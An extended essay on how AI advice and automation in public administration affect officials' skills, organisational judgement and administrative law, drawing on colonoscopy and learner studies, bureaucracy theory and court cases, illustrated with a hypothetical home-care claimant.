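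Nobody can observe the same official both with and without a history of machine advice, so researchers need to allocate the advice at random. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some decision-makers always have the advice, some never have it, some start at staggered dates and others stop at staggered dates. On any date, researchers can compare people who have just lost the advice with people who have never had it. Of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

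Software can be worth using even if it has a negative skilling effect. Suppose officials who have never had it get 75% of claims right, officials using it for the first time get 85%, and officials who have used it for two years get 80% with it and 70% without it. The long-term users have lost half of the initial benefit, perhaps because they check less, but they still do better with the software than officials who have never had it. Their lower unaided accuracy matters if the system fails or the authority withdraws it. It may also matter while the software is running, because recognising a bad recommendation takes some of the same ability.

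### Experienced doctors

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software before and after doctors began to use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews their results. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after it. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

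This is a before-and-after comparison, so it does not measure the effect on doctors' skill. Zhou objects that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether chance alone determined which patients in the later group had an unaided examination. The two groups of patients also differed, though one known difference supports the study's finding. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because doctors find adenomas more often in men. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could explain some of the fall in detection. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

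*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises another published objection, that the doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas or advanced growths per examination, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The point about adenomas is weaker than it sounds, because the average number found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a fall of about a fifth, the same as in the headline measure, though the study was too small to exclude chance. Advanced growths held steady at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the data are also compatible with a fall of nearly half.

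A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they had it, and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After removal |
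|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the software was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's figure was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the software to teach doctors something lasting. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, but nearly all of the gain that remained after its removal disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

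The Norwegian trial had no group that never used the software, so it cannot measure the skilling effect either. The less experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase took place, on average, about 17 months after those in the first. Doctors at that stage might normally improve with practice, in which case a flat result could hide a failure to learn, as with the recruits in the invented table. However, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant improvement with time itself. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

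The studies may not conflict, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Zhou mentions separate research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. If that habit persisted into unaided examinations, the Polish doctors may have been waiting for marks that never appeared. That problem would come from alternating between two ways of working, and it might disappear after a few weeks without the software.

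Aviation is a closer parallel to deciding claims than spotting polyps is. According to Margondai and colleagues, research on pilots found that automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

### Learners

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu, Christian and colleagues, came much closer to measuring a skilling effect. The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot based on GPT-5 that already had the answer to each problem, and gave the others no AI help. After 10 to 15 minutes, they removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone worked on three final problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

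| Task and number analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never helped | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest, 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension, 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but participants with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The rule therefore removed 43 people from the unaided group and only 6 from the chatbot group, which left more weak participants in the chatbot group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared, so its skilling effect of −0.06 is the better estimate for fractions.

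Giving up explains only part of that gap. In the second experiment, participants who had been given the chatbot solved 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others, and the difference in how often the two groups skipped problems could be due to chance. People who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This suggests that hints do less harm, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, and their choice probably reflects how motivated they were. Those who had the chatbot but reported not using it solved 89%, well above the 77% solved by the group that never had it.

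Participants who copied answers missed the practice that the others got, and they may also have become less willing to make an effort. They had not forgotten how to do fractions, since adults do not forget that in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder than before. They tested people immediately afterwards, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for a day or grows over months of use.

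Studies of people learning something new fit the idea of never-skilling better. Liu and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A version designed to guide students partly prevented this harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Developers with help understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average. Some ways of using the AI kept developers thinking about the problem and preserved their learning. Liu and colleagues list this study among those with small samples.

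Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such results in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They argue that people develop an ability by attempting something, failing and revising, and that seeing finished work is no substitute. A recruit who reads a hundred well-drafted decisions on home care may therefore learn less than one who drafts twenty bad ones that a supervisor then corrects.

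Research on earlier tools gives some reason to doubt that people who rely on machines lose the ability to judge. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills. They hypothesise that generative AI might differ because it composes arguments as well as doing calculations.

Surveys of AI users cannot show whether relying on AI weakens judgement. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute in three waves over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and respondents became less confident that they could prove difficult answers correct. But lower confidence does not establish lower ability, and the study had no comparison group without AI. Respondents' answers were right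 95% of the time on the simplest problem and 48% on the most complex, which shows that some problems were harder than others but not that anyone's unaided skill declined. Fan (2026) points out a similar limitation of large usage records in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, which is that they capture what people do with AI but not whether they could do it alone. An agency's log of decided claims has the same limitation.

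### From clinics and classrooms to benefits offices

None of these studies measured whether adjudicators lose skill. The nearest evidence concerns one judge, who decided whether to release defendants before trial while researchers randomly varied whether an algorithm's advice was available. Wang and Baiocchi report that Imai and colleagues (2023) tested whether advice in some cases affected the judge's later decisions and found no sign that it did, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect. Even if the advice had affected later decisions, that would not necessarily mean the judge had lost skill.

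The experiments on learners apply best to recruits, who also have to absorb unfamiliar material and are tempted to copy. The finding about persistence may apply more widely, because ringing Mrs Novak's surgery about her tablets is optional and tedious, like a fraction problem that a participant can skip. But officials have training, supervisors and claimants who may appeal, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants earned the same whatever they answered. The colonoscopy results apply less well, because spotting a polyp mainly involves looking. Doctors can also have a growth examined in a laboratory, while officials seldom learn whether a refusal was right. Because practice without feedback teaches little, officials who work without software may have less skill to lose.

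Losing some abilities matters more than losing others. Meehl and his successors found that formulas usually predict at least as well as people. If that holds for falls, an authority with a reliable formula loses little when its officials get worse at predicting them. It loses more when they get worse at noticing that a claimant has stopped undressing, because the formula does not detect this.

That second kind of loss would hardly show up in ordinary measures of accuracy. If the guidance gives the wrong answer in 2 of every 100 claims, and experienced officials who used to catch both now catch neither, their average accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, which would probably not show up in a small trial. Researchers would do better to test officials on claims chosen because a rule gives the wrong answer in them. They would also need a standard of correctness, such as agreement among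 experienced officials.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling from crafts to character in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Applied to officials, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Practical wisdom depends on moral skills, such as noticing that a claimant is ashamed to ask for help.
2. People acquire and keep these skills by using them repeatedly in real situations.
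3. Software that makes or recommends decisions removes many of those situations.
4. Nothing else gives officials equivalent practice.
5. Officials who rely on such software will therefore have weaker moral skills and less practical wisdom.

Vallor does not think this outcome is inevitable, since people can also use technology in ways that develop moral skills. The argument's premises also differ in strength. Premise 2 combines a claim about acquiring skills with a claim about keeping them. Aristotle held that people become just by acting justly, and the experiments on learners give some indirect support to the idea that skill comes from practice. It is much less certain that a kind and perceptive official becomes less so after five years of approving recommendations, and the studies of doctors and students did not test moral perception.

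Whether Premise 3 is true depends on what the software does. A program that checks whether savings are below a limit takes over work that needed almost no moral skill. An authority that replaces home visits with a scored form removes much more work that requires such skill, because a visitor might have noticed that the bed had not been slept in.

The main reply addresses premise 4. An official has only so much attention, and routine files use it up. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), which is mostly about soldiers, also treats judgement as a finite resource. Suppose an official decides forty files in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. If software could handle thirty routine files without supervision, she would have 48 minutes for each of the other ten. She would get more practice at difficult judgement and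 have time for a proper conversation with Mrs Novak.

That reply is strong for an experienced official whose manager lets her keep the extra time, but it fails if the manager fills that time with thirty more difficult files. It is also weaker for recruits, who usually learn on the easy files that the software would take. And it depends on the software correctly identifying routine files, although the claim from the woman in the armchair looks routine on paper. If the software instead recommends an answer in every case, including the difficult ones, it may save time but leave the official no judgement to practise.

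### Organisations that stop noticing

An authority can lose the ability to notice its software's errors even if all its officials keep their skills. The management scholar Jemielniak argues in *The Optimization Trap* that AI often makes organisations less rational while improving their predictions. He describes four ways this happens: the organisation replaces a goal with something measurable, its staff defer to the system's output, the data leave out the particulars of each case, and people stop asking whether they are pursuing the right target because the results look precise. He concludes that an organisation that relies on such systems becomes "progressively less able to detect the situations in which those systems are misleading".

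His best example is a healthcare algorithm that decided which patients would receive extra care. Its designers used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of need. Health services had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. It predicted costs well, so a manager monitoring its ordinary results would not have seen the problem.

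A fall in overrides can mislead managers about a program's accuracy. Suppose a home-care program gives a wrong recommendation in 10 of every 100 claims. Officials who recognise 60% of the errors will override 6 recommendations, but if they later recognise only 20%, they will override 2. A manager who treats overrides as a count of errors would conclude that errors had fallen by two thirds, when the program had not changed and the officials had become worse at checking it.

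A team's shared knowledge can also decay without anyone noticing. The McCombs School of Business's *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse* describes modelling in which AI lets individuals specialise so quickly that they no longer understand one another's work or remember who knows what. In a benefits office, for example, the official who would have recognised a pattern in a claimant's dizzy spells may never hear about them. The modelling result would need confirming in real offices.

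Jemielniak's colleague Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, accepts that the four problems are real but rejects the general conclusion. She argues that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised organisation. Research from the 1970s onwards describes organisations that correct errors within their existing rules without questioning the rules, and the managers who launched the Challenger suppressed doubts without using AI. She also objects that a collection of failures cannot establish what AI does to organisations in general, since human panels and legal precedents fail systematically too. In her view, the cases show what designers and managers need to get right. She treats it as an empirical question whether people and software together question their assumptions more or less than people alone, and finds the evidence mixed.

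Przegalinska is right about the comparison, because Jemielniak does not measure any organisation's ability to notice errors with and without AI. He identifies ways that ability could decline but does not show that it usually does. The healthcare algorithm also supports her point that software can make a pattern of decisions easier to examine. Researchers could trace the unfairness to a single choice, the use of cost as a measure of need. If hundreds of doctors had each slightly underestimated their Black patients' needs, researchers would have had no formula to inspect.

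## Why public administration leaves room for judgement

Anyone who wants officials to keep their judgement has to answer an older view that they should use as little of it as possible. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber described an ideal official who decides by calculable rules and "without regard for persons". Neither a claimant's charm or family nor the official's own sympathy affects the decision. Weber contrasted this official with the courtiers and local notables who ran earlier states and did favours for people they liked. By his standard, a program of coded rules looks better than any person, and 4TU.Ethics' essay on AI in bureaucracy, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is subtitled "The Perfect Bureaucrat?".

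Weber himself noticed that poor people often want officials to make up for their disadvantages, which formal equality does not do. He also warned that expert administration can put power beyond ordinary citizens' understanding (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

The American political scientist Herbert Simon thought officials were too limited to decide perfectly. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he described administrators as "human beings who satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". To satisfice is to set an acceptable standard, look at options one at a time and take the first that meets it. An official who wants a carer to visit Mrs Novak at nine every day might ring agencies in turn and book the first that offers one, without checking whether the next has someone better. Simon thought organisations compensate for limited minds with rules, forms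 and training, which settle much of a decision before the official begins.

Faster computers should steadily reduce the need for judgement where officials use it only because they cannot calculate enough. Simon, who helped write one of the first AI programs, expected computers to take over a great deal of managers' work. But he also held that nobody can derive a value from facts alone, however much computing power they have. Legislatures would ideally supply the values, but they often supply only a word like "safely" and leave officials to work out what it requires.

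### Officials who make policy

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about officials who deal with the public directly, including teachers and police officers. Lipsky wrote that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002). He argued that these officials work with vague rules and are always short of time and money, because a better service attracts more claimants. Managers cannot watch every encounter. Officials therefore invent shortcuts, and a shortcut that they apply to thousands of people works as a policy. Lipsky's "discretion" includes both the legal freedom to choose between outcomes and the leeway that officials have only because nobody is checking.

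Suppose the home-care officials have 12 minutes for each file and ring only claimants who write that they cannot wash or dress. They have in effect added a condition to the statute that people who play down their difficulties get no further attention. Mrs Novak wrote that she washes and dresses herself slowly, so nobody rings her. Lipsky's account shows why officials must make such choices under a vague statute, but it does not show that they make them well.

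The pressures are moral as well as practical, as Zacka (2017) recounts in *When the State Meets the Street*. He worked for eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency. On his first morning, he had to turn away people who had come for help with heating costs, because the office had just stopped seeing anyone without an appointment. A man with two screaming children shouted at him. Zacka felt urges to drop everything and help the man, to put him in his place, and to carry on as if nothing had happened. He stared blankly and said he was just doing his job. That afternoon, a case manager told him to send her anyone he thought needed to be seen, so he did have some discretion.

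Zacka argues that under daily pressure such impulses become lasting dispositions, which he calls the caregiver, the enforcer and the indifferent. A caregiver might spend the afternoon on Mrs Novak while other claimants wait. An enforcer would look for signs that she was exaggerating. An indifferent official would note that she dresses herself and move on to the next file. All three may be honest and hard-working, but each has stopped noticing some of what the job demands. Public services have to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful, but these aims often conflict, and sometimes there is no common measure for comparing them. Zacka thinks the right balance depends on the case, so an agency that fixes it in advance prejudges individual cases.

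Zacka recommends variety, both among colleagues and in the signals managers send them. He argues that friction between colleagues with different dispositions helps each notice what they would have missed. His evidence comes from one agency and from other people's fieldwork, and he does not compare decisions made in varied offices with those made in uniform ones. He also blames the narrowing of officials' moral perception on workload and conflicting demands, which long predate AI. An agency that keeps its officials in order to protect judgement may therefore lose that judgement anyway if it doubles their caseload.

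Officials seldom deliberately weigh efficiency against respect. According to Wagenaar (2015), in *Administrative Decision Making*, people make values explicit when routines break down. The administrators he studied still reached decisions that seemed reasonable in the large majority of difficult cases, though refused claimants might have disagreed. If he is right about when people make values explicit, a program that returns an answer for every file gives officials no occasion to ask which values are at stake, however accurate it is. Its designers could create such occasions by making it stop whenever two reasonable ways of weighting those values lead to different results.

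### Mashaw's three models

The American law professor Jerry Mashaw studied disability claims at the Social Security Administration in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983). He defined administrative justice as the qualities of a decision process that provide "arguments for the acceptability of its decisions" (quoted in *Thinking about Administrative Justice*, Administrative Law Matters). Critics of the disability programme had three different ideas of what those qualities were, and Mashaw turned each into a model.

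| Model | Why a decision is acceptable | Who typically makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic rationality | It is accurate and cost little to reach | An official in a hierarchy, applying rules to a file |
| Professional treatment | It serves the claimant's needs | An expert who knows the claimant |
| Moral judgement | It is fair to those with competing claims | An independent adjudicator who has heard them |

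Under bureaucratic rationality, an authority tries to minimise the combined cost of errors and of making decisions. Suppose it decides 1,000 claims on paper and gets 100 wrong, with each error causing £2,000 of harm. Visiting every claimant would cost £100,000 but prevent only 30 errors, or £60,000 of harm. Visiting only the 200 most doubtful claimants would be worthwhile, because it would cost £20,000 and prevent 25 errors, or £50,000 of harm. Software that correctly identifies those 200 serves this aim very well. Mrs Novak would probably get a visit, since the authority's statistical model gives her a middling probability of qualifying. Accurate automation preserves nearly everything valued under bureaucratic rationality, though somebody still has to set a monetary value on the harm of a wrongful refusal.

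A social worker who followed the professional treatment model would look beyond whether Mrs Novak qualifies. She would ask about the tablets, find out that Mrs Novak minds strangers more than she minds help, and look for other support if the statute did not cover her. A language model could preserve some of this expertise by suggesting the call to the surgery. Automation would most likely lose the relationship, and with it things that people say only to someone they have come to trust. After eight months at an American child-welfare agency, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) concluded in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* that algorithms can also support caseworkers' discretion if the agency's own procedures support them too.

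The moral judgement model resembles a court. Mrs Novak would put her case to somebody independent, who would also consider the people waiting for the same carers and decide what "safely" fairly requires. Software could preserve this impartiality and keep a full record. But if the authority has fixed the threshold, she can only argue about whether she meets it. Her argument that an 82-year-old should not have to fall a third time before she counts as unsafe would change nothing. A language model could read that argument and reply to it, but the authority would still have to decide whether the reply could change the rule.

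Mashaw found each model attractive but thought they competed with one another. Independent hearings make decisions slower and more expensive, and letting experts use their own methods makes results less uniform. His scheme shows which arguments for a decision would become stronger under automation and which would become weaker. It is not an argument against automation, since he largely defended bureaucratic rationality for disability claims. Busch and Henriksen found a similar division in *Digital discretion*, a review of 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017. They suggest that technology which influences or replaces officials' discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

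In *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models*, the legal scholar Paul Daly suggests that reactions to automation have shown that people sometimes expect professional treatment and moral judgement even from officials who have no professional training and do not act as adjudicators. Claimants may therefore want a benefits office to be accurate and also to show the care and fairness they look for from doctors and judges. If so, an agency may not realise that its clerks were providing care and fairness until it has replaced them.

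Some gains and losses also depend on management. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) draws on interviews with 43 insiders in Danish government, who described automation as both supporting and undermining good administration. Roehl concluded that agencies can expect the risks as soon as they automate, but that the benefits require work from managers.

### AI as an indifferent official

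In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2023) applies Zacka's ideas to software. She argues that a government AI system often resembles a street-level official, though people usually think of it as a neutral tool or as something like a policymaker. It can therefore be said to have a moral disposition, which she argues is often indifference. Because the same system handles everyone, it can also make the dispositions in an agency too uniform. If Zacka is right that officials need colleagues who see things differently to correct them, an agency that replaces its officials with one system loses that correction.

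The same variety also produces the inconsistency between officials that makes asylum decisions look like a lottery. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of trouble that the form does not reveal, and each of three officials notices a different kind. If they work alone and get their files at random, they catch a third of the troubles, as does a program that detects only one kind. Variety therefore doesn't improve accuracy unless officials discuss their files, but it spreads the misses across all three kinds. A claimant who applies twice has a 5 in 9 chance that at least one official notices her trouble, whereas the program will miss the same two kinds of claimant however often they apply.

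Vredenburgh's worry applies most strongly to an agency that uses a single program with fixed rules. Language models are easier to vary, and Katz and Zamir's models followed either the law or justice depending on the prompt. An agency could therefore run each claim under both instructions and have an official examine the cases where the results differ. This would imitate the variety among officials, but it would not reproduce the way they learn from arguing with each other.

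McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, denies that algorithms are themselves sites of discretion. On this view, the danger is that automation changes the relationships between the people involved and reduces their discretion and commitment. Calling a program indifferent usefully describes how it treats Mrs Novak, but it can distract from the people who decided what the program would ignore.

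### From the street to the system

Bovens and Zouridis traced how such people gained their power in two Dutch agencies. For much of the twentieth century, officials at the student grants department knew many applicants personally and had great freedom to decide what to give them. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. In one case they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education.

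The department began to use computers in the mid-1960s. Each step it automated required standard information from the step before, and by the early 1980s officials did little except accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in contrast to Lipsky's street-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the department became a system-level bureaucracy, in which the remaining staff designed systems, linked them to other agencies' records, ran a help desk and handled objections.

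Speeding fines changed in a similar way. A police officer used to be able to let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Since 1990, cameras and computers have issued fixed fines under a law that made no allowance for missing signs.

Discretion remained because designers had to define vague terms and choose which records to link. In the student system, they translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, lists the equivalent choices for systems that learn from data: which features to use, what to train on, where to set thresholds and how to handle exceptions. Whoever moves the home-care threshold from 0.2 to one third changes the result for every claimant between those values, which gives them power over more people than any street-level official had.

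This is arguably an improvement. An official could quietly give a girl less because she could sew, but a designer would have to write that rule down, and the public would be unlikely to accept it. Citizens can debate a written rule before it affects anyone. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions were legally much better when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. The halfway stage, with an official in front of a screen, may therefore be worse than either of the others.

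But the argument depends on people making these choices openly, and in the Dutch cases they did not. Bovens and Zouridis report that nobody explicitly debated whether the change was desirable. They recommend that parliament review how designers translate laws into software and that agencies publish their decision trees online. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, likewise argue that AI does not inevitably erase responsibility, and that people's design decisions are to blame when it does.

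Publishing the rules also reveals less about newer systems. With a published decision tree, a critic can trace a refusal to the branch that caused it. If the authority instead instructs a language model to decide whether a claimant "manages safely", a critic cannot tell from the published instruction which claimants the model will count as managing safely. The authority would also have to publish the model's decisions on a large set of sample claims.

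Even perfect openness would not replace the person who meets the claimant. A visitor who finds that a bed has not been slept in can help that claimant and also tell her manager that the guidance on falls is failing. Bovens and Zouridis suggest substitutes, such as hardship clauses, panels of claimants and a guarantee that staff will look at a person's situation on request. Most of these depend on somebody complaining or asking, and people who play down their difficulties on a form seem unlikely to do either.

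How much an agency loses by removing officials from decisions depends largely on the law it applies. Bovens and Zouridis observe that rules with an if/then structure are much easier to automate than laws that list interests for an official to weigh. An agency loses little when the law sets a savings limit, but with a test like "manages safely", designers have to settle a disputed question without meeting anyone it affects. Not all discretion has to move to designers. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) makes a conceptual case that AI can also enlarge officials' discretion while keeping them accountable.

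### Changing what people value

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman question whether the values people use to weigh automation's gains against its losses stay the same, as the argument so far has assumed. They contrast equitable justice, in which a judge or official uses discretion to fit the decision to the case, with codified justice, which puts standardisation first, and predict that automation will move legal institutions and the public towards codified justice. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, lawyers usually expect law to respond to a new technology by updating its rules, but Re and Solow-Niederman think the values behind the rules change too.

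In the process Re and Solow-Niederman describe, agencies adopt automated decisions because they are cheap and look impartial, and people come to judge a decision by whether it matches others like it. Individual treatment then starts to look slow and arbitrary, which gives lawmakers a reason to remove the parts of the law that require it. They imagine this happening to a definition of murder that requires a "malignant heart". Proving this requires a human moral judgement, which would seem inefficient and distracting once machines could apply the rest of the definition.

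In home care, the legislature might replace "cannot manage safely" with a score based on falls, washing and dressing. The woman who sleeps in her armchair would score too low to be entitled to care. Refusing her would no longer be a mistake, so anyone monitoring the system for errors would not find one. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, Van Grunsven (2026) raises the related concern that automated adjudication makes it harder for law to help people see moral matters they had overlooked.

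Re and Solow-Niederman do not think the shift is inevitable. It would not necessarily be a loss either, since people sometimes give up a value for good reasons. The Dutch ministry used to regard a student grant as more of a favour than a right, and few students would want that attitude back. A change in values is a loss only if people who understood both kinds of justice would still want the old values, and such people are harder to find once one kind has disappeared.

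The evidence for the prediction is mixed. Dutch legislators rewrote the law on grants and speeding in a form that computers could apply, as predicted, although rising student numbers also pushed the grants department towards standard rules. Ordinary citizens may react differently. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens' Expectations* found in survey experiments in Norway that when officials use AI, people sometimes want officials who are more like themselves and tend to care less about technical expertise. That looks more like a demand for human contact than a preference for standardisation, but a survey cannot show what people will want after twenty years of automated decisions.

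After about ten years, by the mid-1990s, the Dutch students were complaining in large numbers. The managers agreed that the organisation had lost sight of the students, so they reorganised it again and began building a larger computer system.

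## What the law requires of whoever decides a case

The Dutch students complained to the grants department, but a refused claimant can also go to court. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) explains that English courts look for errors in the process, check that the authority stayed within its legal powers, and ask whether a reasonable authority could have reached the result. They do not usually ask whether the decision was the best one. An accurate program can therefore make unlawful decisions. Whoever decides Mrs Novak's claim must keep any discretion open and not hand it to someone without authority, weigh what is relevant and ignore what is not, hear her, and give the actual reasons. Judges developed these duties with human officials in mind.

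A plan for unemployment-benefit appeals in Nevada tests all of these requirements. The state's employment department intended to use a Google service, Vertex AI Studio, to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale (2025) describes the procedure in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*. The tool takes the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, and provides its own analysis. The human referee who rules on the appeal reviews the recommendation and signs it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises the document and the department investigates the discrepancy.

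### Keeping discretion open

Fettering means unlawfully giving up discretion by applying a fixed policy without considering the individual case. In the leading English decision, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a statute gave the Board discretion to make grants towards industrial equipment, and the Board refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, challenged the refusal and lost. Lord Reid explained that an authority with many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

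The law still allows considerable use of software. Mrs Novak's authority has discretion to add weekend visits for people who live alone, and it could have a program decline them for anyone with a relative living nearby. But she must be able to tell someone who can make an exception that her son works every weekend. Otherwise, the program fetters the authority's discretion, however sensible its rule is. A language model could read her explanation and grant the exception, though it seems unsettled whether a court would accept this as the authority itself being willing to listen.

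The law professor Yee-Fui Ng, whose book Pasquale discusses, thinks that British and Australian courts may also find fettering where an official relies too heavily on technology and does not exercise her own discretion. Ng adds that American law has no such doctrine, so a Nevada claimant would need another argument. A British court might well be interested in what happens in Nevada when a referee disagrees with the draft. Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but if referees came to see it as a penalty, they would have a reason to sign drafts they doubted, as did the Polish job-centre counsellors who had to justify every change.

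The authority must provide care to someone who cannot manage safely, so it has no discretion to fetter. Its guidance about three months without a fall cannot change what the statute means, so an official who refuses the woman in the armchair only because of that guidance makes an error of law. If the statute itself contained the three-month test, the official would have to apply it, and the woman would have to persuade the legislature to change it.

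### Handing the decision to a machine

An official generally has to use a legal power personally or through people with authority to act for her. British ministers decide through their civil servants, which the courts accepted in *Carltona* (1943) because ministers answer to Parliament for what civil servants do. A program is not a civil servant, but a legislature can make its decisions count as an official's. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the minister's decisions if one of the minister's officers is responsible for its operation. Australian social security law likewise treats a program's decision as the decision of the head of the department. The statute governing Mrs Novak's claim has no such clause, so an official has to decide it.

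The official can still have help. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of a South African arbitrator's award while working as his trainee in 1999. The losing company objected that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. Milo had drafted from the arbitrator's views and directions, and the arbitrator then restructured and edited the text. In Nevada's procedure, by contrast, the tool produces an analysis and a result before the referee has to form any view. An unemployed claimant also cannot negotiate how the ruling will be written.

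A computer-generated letter may not count as a legal decision if no official reached the conclusion it states. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer entered details into a template system, which generated a letter accepting a lump sum of about A$839,000. According to the letter, that figure included interest. Mr Pintarich paid it, but the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest.

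Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He wrote that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static", because technology now allows decisions to happen without human mental input. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could disown something it had issued in the form of a decision.

The majority's test could help or harm Mrs Novak. If a faulty program sent her a refusal, she could argue that nobody had refused her yet. If it sent her a grant, the authority could use the same argument to take it back, perhaps after she had told her neighbour that she no longer needed help. She might also have nothing to challenge, since Australia's main judicial review statute allows people to challenge "decisions". A clause like the one in the social security legislation would solve that problem. Kerr's approach solves it without one, but it would hold agencies to more of their software's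 mistakes.

Germany settled the matter by legislation. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is an area in which courts largely accept the authority's own evaluation, as they do with examination marks. Under this rule, software could not decide on Mrs Novak's weekend visits, because that decision is discretionary. The rule gives much less protection to judgements such as whether she manages safely. German lawyers treat most open terms of this kind as having one correct legal meaning, which courts can check in full, so section 35a does not in itself prevent a machine from applying them.

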